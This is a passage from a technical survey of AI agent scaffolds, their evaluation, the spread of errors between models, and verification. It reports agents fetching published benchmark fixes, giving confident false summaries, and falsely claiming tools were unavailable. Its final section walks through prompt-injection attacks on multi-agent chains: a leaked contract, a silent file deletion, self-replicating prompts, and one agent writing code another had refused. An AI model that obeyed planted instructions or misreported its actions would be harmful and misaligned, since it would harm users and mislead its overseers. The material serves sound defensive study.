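Here μ is the average of all scores, α is the model's average minus μ, and β is the scaffold's average minus μ. The interaction γ is the pair's average minus the sum of μ, α and β, and ε is one run's score minus the pair's average. Without an interaction, model A would score 59 − 9 + 4 = 54 in the elaborate scaffold. It scores 60, so γ is 6. Model B would score 72 there but scores 66, so γ is −6.

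The elaborate scaffold raises model A's score by 20 points and lowers model B's by 4, so the average gain of 8 points describes neither model. If we square each term and sum over the four scores, the model accounts for 61% of the variation, the scaffold for 12% and their interaction for 27%. A leaderboard that listed only A in the elaborate scaffold and B in the plain one would show B ahead by 10 points, but B leads by 30 points when both use the plain scaffold and by 6 when both use the elaborate one.

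Real leaderboards contain such cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result in Bulut's comparison, 53%, with EPAM's coding agent. GPT-4o scored only 26% with the same agent, but 38% to 39% with two other scaffolds, Agentless and AutoCodeRover. Changes to EPAM's software may explain some of this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that three EPAM entries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, submitted on different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

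### Making the comparison fair

Two scaffolds can be compared fairly only if they have the same budget, just like a group and a single agent. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, limited Claude Opus 4.5 to 8 million tokens per run in both its own simple scaffold and Claude Code. Claude Code might have needed more, so METR (2026) repeated the test with a limit of 32 million tokens, and the result barely changed.

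Repeated runs show how much scores vary when nothing in the setup changes. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then reran many of these combinations unchanged. Mini-SWE-agent is a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold.

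Few published comparisons use enough tasks to rule out chance. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of 12 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of 5 points 80% of the time. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on τ-bench differed by 27 points between scaffolds, but this was a difference of 4 tasks out of 15, each run once.

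Neither scaffold should have been tuned on the tasks, and the models should not be able to look up the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. A scaffold with a better web tool would have looked better at programming. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Faulty connections between a scaffold and a benchmark, or faulty records of the results, can also be mistaken for a scaffold effect. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Bulut found two SWE-bench runs whose files marked most or all tasks as failures, although their reported scores were 53% and 70%. Including those two runs would have made the estimated variance of the interaction more than five times as large.

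### How far scaffolds move scores

Some readings of the SWE-bench leaderboard suggest that scaffolds matter almost as much as models. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score varied by 29.8 points across nine scaffolds, while the top thirty entries span only 8.8 points. When they fitted separate effects for models and scaffolds, the model effects spanned 47.9 points and the scaffold effects 37.6.

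But ranges depend on the best and worst cases, and scaffolds matter less in Bulut's analysis of variance on the same leaderboard. Across all 166 runs, the model accounts for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. Among models run with more than one scaffold and scaffolds run with more than one model, the model's share is 81%, the scaffold's 14% and the pairing's 5%. That group has only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has far more such combinations, and its shares are 88%, 8% and 4%.

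These shares also depend on which models the sample includes. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and models improved greatly over that period, so the model's share was bound to be large. It would probably be smaller among the models a developer might choose between today.

Bulut also tried to predict the score of a new model-scaffold pair from the scores of the model and the scaffold in other pairs. On SWE-bench, the predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Using only the model's average score in other scaffolds gave an error of 7.2 points, so information about the scaffold did not help. On Terminal-Bench it helped slightly, reducing the error from 4.9 to 4.1 points.

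Changing the scaffold usually moves a recent model's coding score by a few points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The largest gap between scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons on their larger set of tasks.

There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because it does not continue a reply that reaches the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Adding tools can also lower performance. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on long series of requests to change one code repository. None of the three scaffolds with more tools completed more series than mini-SWE-agent with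 any of four models, and GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate was 29 points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent.

A company's own scaffold is not always best for its models. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower with Anthropic's scaffold than with the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher with OpenAI's, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The Opus average combines a loss of 9 points on work in code repositories with a gain of 24 on contest problems, though Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data.

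The kind of task can matter more than the choice between two coding scaffolds. In tests by Ursekar and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent was the best of five ready-made scaffolds on OfficeQA and BrowseComp-Plus but the worst on GAIA. Such differences partly cancel out when averaged over many benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four scaffolds this way and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times that of scaffold effects.

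Scaffolds can differ more in cost than in success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between three scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed by up to fortyfold. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10% more with some others.

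### Drawing out an ability or extending it

Suppose a new scaffold raises a model's average score from 30% to 50%. The average alone can't show whether the scaffold made the model more reliable on tasks it already solved occasionally, which is elicitation, or let the system solve tasks the model had never solved before. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of gain expansion.

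The researchers used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. (The similar-looking pass^k is the chance that all of them do.) If a tester records n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the record are all failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The tester then averages over all tasks.

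When a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, a system that leads with one attempt per task can lose that lead with more attempts. A system that always solves the same 50 tasks out of 100 scores 50% with any number of attempts, while one that has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt scores 30% with one attempt but 97% with ten.

Kim and colleagues optimized scaffolds with Meta-Harness and made as many as 128 attempts per task. They also ran a stronger model, or the same model with more reasoning, in the original scaffold. These are the results on LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from 100 case descriptions.

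| System | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original scaffold | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimized scaffold | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, original scaffold | 28.0% | 60% |

At one attempt, the small model with the optimized scaffold beat a model about six times its size by 16 points, but it fell behind from 11 attempts on. With the optimized scaffold, the small model solved 49 of the 53 cases it had solved at least once with the original scaffold, plus 7 new ones. Those 49 cases account for about five sixths of the gain at one attempt, so most of the gain came from eliciting ability the model already had. The larger model's final lead was only four cases, but it also led at 64 attempts on the two other classification datasets.

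One HotpotQA question, which depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*, is a clear case of expansion. The original scaffold repeated the user's question as its second search, and in 128 attempts it never found the page on the producer, George Litto. The optimized scaffold searched for the film itself, found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. The model could evidently use the page when it was provided, so the scaffold helped by supplying information rather than by improving the model's ability.

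Kim and colleagues emphasize that no optimized scaffold beat the stronger alternative on hard tasks, but the samples are small. Judging by the percentages, there were 41 hard questions on HotpotQA and 63 hard tasks on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps. On HotpotQA, within 128 attempts, the original scaffold solved 29 questions, the optimized ones 29 or 30, and the larger model 32. On AppWorld, the original scaffold solved 52 tasks, the optimized ones solved 56 to 58, and more reasoning also reached 58. The optimized scaffolds therefore did extend what the system could do on AppWorld, by about as much as the extra reasoning did.

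Some apparent gains in ability are only changes in formatting. In one study, exact matching marked "Marcy Playground was formed first" as wrong because the expected answer was "Marcy Playground". Qwen3-32B scored below the much smaller Qwen3-8B under this rule, and a scaffold that only shortened the answers would have appeared to improve the model's ability. The larger model scored higher after the researchers switched to a more lenient check.

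An optimized scaffold can also perform worse on unfamiliar tasks. The one tuned on LawBench and two other datasets chose its prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. On a set of banking questions, it chose a prompt that allowed several labels, although each question had only one. At 64 attempts, the scaffold scored 11 points below the original.

Pass@1 is usually the relevant figure for an ordinary user, because picking out the one good answer among 64 requires a test that recognizes it. Pass@k matters more where such a test exists, as in much programming. It also matters for misuse, since an attacker may need only one working exploit and can try each candidate.

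### Whether better models make scaffolds unnecessary

A scaffold often makes up for something the model does badly, such as planning or keeping track of a list. Developers can then train the next model to do this without the scaffold. If that keeps happening, an elaborate scaffold is useful only until the next model comes out.

The SWE-bench leaderboard offers some support for this argument. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, report that the OpenHands scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 points with a stronger model. *Harness Engineering* (2026) notes that mini-SWE-agent, with about 100 lines of code, has reported scores in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, although the scores come from different models and dates.

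METR's tests support the argument more directly. Its ReAct scaffold alternates actions and results, while Claude Code and Codex have long prompts and other features tuned for their companies' models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold gave the longer time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe, METR's other scaffold, in 14.5% of the samples with GPT-5.

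Part of the shrinking gap on SWE-bench may be a ceiling effect. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of the easier tasks in all three scaffolds, which leaves little room for a better scaffold to improve the score. METR's tasks also had no user to answer questions, whereas Claude Code and Codex are built for interactive work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more if the user wished.

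Hu and colleagues found the reverse of the leaderboard pattern on harder, more open-ended work. When the task was to write a whole program or carry out a project with an existing repository, only the stronger models benefited from a complex scaffold. Adding five components to mini-SWE-agent raised Qwen3.7-Max's score on the program-writing tasks by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2. File-handling tools and subagents designed for the task helped most consistently, while general-purpose subagents and compressing the record could lower scores. All the models ran with reasoning mode off, which may have left more for the scaffold to contribute.

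Scaffolds also help when a model is limited by what fits in the prompt. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, with a tight context window, a change to the scaffold raised the number of solved SWE-bench tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The change also helped three other models.

One explanation that fits the evidence is that scaffolding that provides instructions for how to work is losing value, while scaffolding that gives a model access to information is not. Training can teach a model to plan, but it can't supply a page that the search never returned or a file that doesn't fit in the context window. A strong model can write some of the code for that access itself, as in recursive language models, but it still needs a scaffold to run the code.

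### What this means for tests before release

A test measures a model with the scaffolds available at the time, but people may use the model for years. In late 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, reported within about a week that a scaffold based on Claude Code did drastically better than the team's own. Correcting grading errors widened the gap. The same model and product showed no advantage on METR's tasks, so finding no advantage on one set of tasks is only weak evidence that there will be none on another.

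In December 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common measure for improvements made after training, called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a model with a new scaffold matches one trained with ten times the compute and no scaffold, the gain is 10. They surveyed published techniques, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and cheap fine-tuning, and found that most gains exceeded 5 and some exceeded 20.

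*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, still cites a range of 5 to 20. The survey behind that range covered models from 2023 and earlier, so the range may be too high for today's models on standard coding tasks. A scaffold's gain can also depend on the number of attempts. On LawBench, the optimized scaffold was worth more than a sixfold increase in model size when the model had one attempt, but less than that when it had 64.

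To avoid underestimating a model, evaluators try to find a scaffold that suits it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's evaluators try scaffolds such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex on a small development set and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the chosen scaffold six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Afterwards they check for cheating and for runs that needed more tokens. The choice can differ by model, since preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

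In its checklist, UK AISI asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the tuning and report failed attempts as well as successful ones. The checklist covers prompts, tools, multi-agent arrangements and picking the best of several answers. The institute also considers who might use the model, because a skilled attacker with plenty of compute can get more out of it than a novice. It has offered outsiders a bounty for agent scaffolds, so it depends less on its own staff's ideas.

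A scaffold can change a model's measured safety as well as its measured ability. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras tested six models in about 63,000 trials. A ReAct scaffold and a multi-agent scaffold each changed the rate of safe answers by less than one percentage point compared with calling the model directly. A third scaffold, which divided the input among separate calls and merged the results, lowered the rate by 7.3 points. Between 40% and 89% of that drop occurred because the scaffold disrupted the format of the test questions, so the drop is weaker evidence of how the models would behave in use.

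Some evaluators and developers allow for later gains by projecting a fixed time ahead or by testing again. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated time horizons aggressively over the next six months and judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held, though it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective training compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a single good technique could improve a model more than a fourfold increase in training compute would.

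A six-month margin also has to cover more improvement than it used to. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time of time horizons at about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months. Most of that growth comes from new models, which developers can test before release. But anyone could build a better scaffold for an older model, and if the model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model.

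## Tracing errors that pass from one model to the next

As time horizons grow, composed systems take on tasks with more steps, and each step can fail. If a task takes 20 steps and each step works 95% of the time, the task succeeds 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. A *verifier*, which is a test, program or model call that checks another call's output, can raise this rate. If it catches 80% of errors and the system repairs all of those, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the task succeeds 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the time.

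This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that any remaining error makes the task fail, that every repair works and that the verifier raises no false alarms. If the verifier also rejects 10% of correct steps, and one in ten of the resulting unnecessary repairs introduces an error, the error rate per step is nearly 2% and the task succeeds only 67% of the time.

### When errors are not independent

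A majority vote helps less when the models make the same mistakes. If three models are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% when they always give the same answer.

Different models' errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

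A chain of models can complete more tasks when its errors are correlated than when they are independent, even if the average error rate is the same. Suppose each task takes 20 steps. Half of all tasks never go wrong, while in the other half each step fails 10% of the time. The average step works 95% of the time, and 56% of tasks succeed, compared with 36% if errors were independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a similar pattern, in which runs tend to end either well or very badly. It treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law.

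*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and attributed this to correlation between steps. But if the average error rate stayed the same, correlation alone would make reliability fall more slowly, so later steps probably also fail more often.

A model's earlier mistakes stay in its record and may lead to new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that something like this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates come from annotated runs, and which steps were wrong is often a matter of opinion. A subagent that starts with an empty record avoids the problem only if its brief doesn't repeat the mistake.

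Checks between agents limit the spread of errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared groups of agents with single agents on matched budgets and found that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator.

### Fourteen types of failure

The standard classification of failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the failures in more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types.

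| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task's instructions; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
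| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping early; checking too little or nothing; checking wrongly |

In an example of withheld information, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had read in the documentation that the username was a phone number. It tried the email address anyway, without reporting the discrepancy, and the login failed.

The runs used older models, so the shares may have changed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same types to classify runs from newer models and found that wrong verification best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Since successful runs often contained wrong verification too, finding it in the log of a failed run doesn't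 prove that it caused the failure.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own files and tools. The researchers found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of them itself.

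Agents also falsely reported that information was unavailable. When its usual browser tool was off, one agent said it had no web access, but it could still fetch web pages from the command line. Other agents can accept such a report and stop trying. In an antitrust case, the lead agent's final document listed an expert report as "not provided", although an agent it had never contacted held the file. Lead agents also routinely submitted their work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

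The scenarios were designed to expose failures, and software did much of the initial sorting, so Shekkizhar and colleagues claim to show which failures occur, not how often. Their 20 types supplement the earlier 14, which assume that all the agents work for the same user.

### What to look for in the logs

Schema validation catches few of these failures, because a false report can still match the schema. To find them, a developer has to compare log entries.

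| Failure | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|
| The brief omits a needed fact | The fact is in the orchestrator's record but not in the subagent's prompt |
| The subagent lacks the right tools | The brief asks for data that none of its listed tools can reach |
| A confident summary hides a failed search | The tool results are errors or empty, but the summary says that nothing exists or gives details with no source |
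| Agents repeat work | Several calls have nearly the same arguments, with no new information between them |
| The run stops early | The number of finished items is smaller than the number requested, or the last result mentions further pages |
| The system loses the original goal | A requirement disappears when the scaffold summarizes the record, or remains there while later steps violate it |

To trace an error from one model to the next, the log must contain each call's full prompt, its list of tools, the raw tool results and the identifier of the call that started it. A log of only the messages between agents could show a confident summary but not the failed search behind it.

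### When subagents lacked the tools they needed

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, describe a case where one omission led to several of these failures. Their benchmark has 15 tasks that use imitation versions of services such as email, Google Calendar and Canvas, a platform for university courses. In one task, an agent has to collect exam details from Canvas and email, then enter them in a spreadsheet. The researchers vary how much data the services contain without changing the task, and they create five versions of every task at each size.

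In a plain ReAct loop, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of data and 34% with 128,000. The researchers then tried other scaffolds on the 128,000-token version.

| Scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Plain ReAct loop | 34.0% |
| Claude Agent SDK, which offers subagents | 26.7% |
| Tool calls from code, researchers' version | 40.0% |
| Tool calls from code, Anthropic's version | 49.3% |

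The run records suggest why the scaffold with subagents did worst. On Canvas tasks, the model started many subagents to collect information about quizzes and assignments but did not give them the tools they needed. The subagents found nothing useful, and the failed attempts took up much of the model's context. The model then started over and did the work itself. As the record grew, the model became less careful and eventually made up some of the quiz and assignment details.

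The drop from 34.0% to 26.7% amounts to five or six of the 75 runs, so it could be partly chance. The SDK also compresses the record and adds other features, so the scores don't isolate the effect of subagents. The run records are better evidence of how this failure happened than of how much subagents lower scores on average.

Models without subagents made similar mistakes when there was a lot of data. In one run, an agent fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found none that qualified and stopped. In another, a model read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Calling tools from code helped because a program can go through every page and pass values along unchanged.

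A scaffold could have caught the Canvas mistake before any subagent ran. If each brief had to list the services its task needed, ordinary code could compare that list with the subagent's tools. A second check could reject any quiz in the spreadsheet that doesn't appear in a tool result.

### Comparing ways to check an answer

An executable test is usually the best check when one is possible, because its results are repeatable and don't depend on a model's judgment. But it covers only what its author thought to test. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that passed its checks because the code compiled, even though it did not enforce the rules of chess. Adding a check against the user's overall goal raised success by 15.6% in ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company.

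Some requirements are hard to turn into a fixed test. An engineer at Anthropic built a system in which one agent planned an app, another wrote it, and a third opened it in a browser and clicked through it like a user. When asked to build a program for making simple video games, a single agent produced one whose games did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system's games were playable, but it cost more than 20 times as much to run. The comparison used only one run of each, and the planner may account for part of the difference.

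In early runs, the evaluating agent found real problems, then decided they were minor and approved the work. The engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its prompt. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the evaluator was no longer needed for parts of the work that the new model could do reliably alone.

#### A different model

A verifier helps only if the answers it accepts are right more often than the original answers. Let a be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones it accepts. If the system keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, the chance that this answer is right approaches

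ta / (ta + f(1 − a))

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are then correct. If the verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, that figure is only about 69%. A lenient verifier can therefore accept nearly all the correct answers and still improve accuracy only a little.

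In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from having models check answers, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model of another family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. The researchers suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their own work. Qwen3 models did this unprompted in 96% of their answers.

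In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude's work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). One review by a fresh copy of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 64 (42.7%). But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude. The result gives only moderate support for mixing models, because an automatic matcher counted the errors and the 56.7% comes from one of the better pairings.

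#### The same model with a fresh context

A fresh copy of a model doesn't see the reasoning that produced the work, so it may be less likely to defend the work. In Song's experiment, however, review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, compared with 27.1% for review in the original session, and the difference was not significant. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

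A fresh copy may also lack information it needs. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) tested a method from Google in which fresh agents review a design without seeing the conversation that led to it. Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 design documents and gave the documents to fresh sessions of Claude Opus.

When the document left out a decision the developer had made, the reviewer noticed 62.4% of the time when given only the document and 94.8% when also given the conversation. It found about 88% of the defects visible in the document itself, with or without the conversation. In one example, the developer had asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document specified five minutes. Someone reading only the document could not know this was wrong.

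The conversations were scripted and stated each decision clearly, so real conversations might help less. Still, the result suggests that a fresh verifier should receive the original requirements, especially if a model has summarized them. Adding more stages did not make up for missing information. Google's five-stage review took five times as long as one reviewer with the same document and found no more of the planted defects.

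#### A person

A person can notice that a system has solved the wrong problem, but rarely has time to check every step. They can check a random sample instead, as in the contract audit. A sample that covers both accepted and rejected work also gives estimates of t and f. The sample should include difficult cases, and two people should label some of it independently, because people also disagree.

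### Whether models favour their own work

Developers often use a separate verifier because they expect models to prefer their own answers. An engineer at Anthropic observed that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work. Controlled tests suggest, however, that much of this apparent favouritism comes from ordinary difficulty in judging answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier experiments with an added comparison. They measured how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If a judge chooses its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference is evidence of favouritism.

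On average, uncertainty about hard questions explained 89.6% of the preference that the earlier experiments had measured. About half the results were no longer statistically significant. But some favouritism remained. For example, Gemma 2 9B still preferred its own answers by 22.9 points on one set of general requests.

These were older models, and studies of newer ones disagree. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that can process images as well as text and found some self-preference in all of them, relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of self-preference among the leading models it used as judges.

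Shared mistakes are probably the bigger problem. In the multiple-choice data from Kim, Garg and colleagues, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right when they would have chosen it too. Switching to another company's model doesn't fully solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge built only to make decisions.

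### Debugging a failed run

To debug a run, a developer needs to find the earliest error that caused the failure, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the mistake step. The visible problem may appear much later. In the Canvas example, the invented quiz details appeared at the end, but the mistake step was probably the call that started subagents without the right tools.

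Software can narrow the search for the step that caused a failure. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on one set of failed runs, a model given raw logs identified the exact step 46.4% of the time. Organizing the logs raised this to 48.8%, and adding a graph of how steps influenced each other, built as the model investigated, raised it to 55.2%. The best method identified the right agent 71.2% of the time and came within three steps of the mistake 84% of the time, so a developer could start with the seven steps centered on its guess. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that every method it tested was better at identifying the agent than the step.

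A developer can work through a failed run in this order:

1. Confirm the failure. Check the result against the original request, and make sure that the test or grader is not at fault. Save the complete log before changing anything.
2. Choose one wrong or missing item in the result and trace it back to the first call where it went wrong. For an invented quiz date, this is the first output that contains the date without a source.
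3. Compare that call's prompt, tools and raw results with what it needed. If something was already missing, continue back to the call that left it out.
4. If the cause is still unclear, write down several possible explanations. Anthropic suggests having separate agents form theories from different evidence, such as logs, files and data, and others try to refute them.
5. Correct only the suspected step and rerun the system from there several times. Also rerun it several times without the correction, because an unchanged run may succeed by chance.
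6. Find out why no verifier caught the error. It may have lacked the requirements, seen only a summary or accepted an answer it could not check.
7. Fix the earliest cause, with ordinary code where possible. Add the failed case to the test set, then rerun tasks that used to work to make sure the fix has not broken them.

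## Protecting the chain from instructions hidden in text

The failures in the last section were accidental, but an attacker can exploit the same route from one model to the next. *Prompt injection* is text in data or tool output that a model wrongly treats as instructions. This can happen because the model receives both instructions and data as ordinary text. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or document that an innocent user's agent later reads. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) traces this kind of attack to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues.

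Chaining models makes hidden instructions a wider problem because one model's output becomes another's prompt. Hostile text that only a cheap, weak model reads directly can reach an agent with far more authority, where it looks like a report from another model in the chain.

### From a web page to an action

Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up a supplier's safety certificates on its website and email a summary to a colleague, Priya. The orchestrator has two subagents. The web reader can only open pages, while the mail agent can attach company files and send email. Someone who wants a copy of the contract has planted a sentence on the website for AI systems to read.

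| Model | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Web reader | A brief and the page | Lists the certificates and adds that the supplier needs the contract sent to a records address |
| Orchestrator | The user's request and the reader's report | Briefs the mail agent to send the summary to Priya and the contract to that address |
| Mail agent | The orchestrator's brief | Sends both |
| Orchestrator | Two confirmations | Tells the user that Priya has the summary |

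The agent that read the page could not send anything. The mail agent could send files, but nothing in its brief showed that half the text came from a stranger. Computer security experts have long called this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into using authority that they lack themselves.

A test run in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) went much the same way. The user wanted a summary of a page on Python that contained an instruction to delete a file. The orchestrator assigned one subagent to do the work and another to verify it. Both fetched the page and carried out the deletion, since a verifier that reads the same hostile source as the worker is exposed to the same attack. The final answer summarized the page and did not mention the missing file.

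A weaker model can hide an attack from a stronger one by rewording it. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model they tested, in charge of subagents running on GPT-4.1-mini, the least resistant. The subagents paraphrased the planted instruction, so Claude Sonnet 4 never received the suspicious wording. On average, one attack succeeded for every 6 to 16 user questions. No attacks succeeded when Claude Sonnet 4 filled every role.

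### How often attacks succeed

In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari tested injected prompts that include an instruction for each model to copy the prompt into its output. The first agent in a chain read a document, and the others refined its answer in turn. When each agent saw only messages from the agents just before it, ordinary injections rarely got past the second agent, but self-copying ones continued down the chain. The self-copying injections' success rate was about 20% lower in this setup than when all agents shared the full history. GPT-4o was easier to exploit than the weaker GPT-3.5 because it copied the prompt and carried out its steps more accurately.

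The researchers also simulated towns of agents that chatted in pairs, each town starting with one infected agent. All ten agents in the smallest town carried the text after about five rounds, and all 50 in the largest after about eleven. The infection died out unless the text also inflated the importance score that determined what agents remembered.

Triedman and colleagues attacked the coordination between agents with planted text that imitated an error report, which an orchestrator normally responds to by trying another route. In three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, a malicious web page got the system to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of trials, averaged over models. Standard injections almost never worked on the same systems. One agent's refusal did not always stop the attack. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the file-reading agent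 wrote it, with a comment warning that nobody should execute it, and a third agent ran it.

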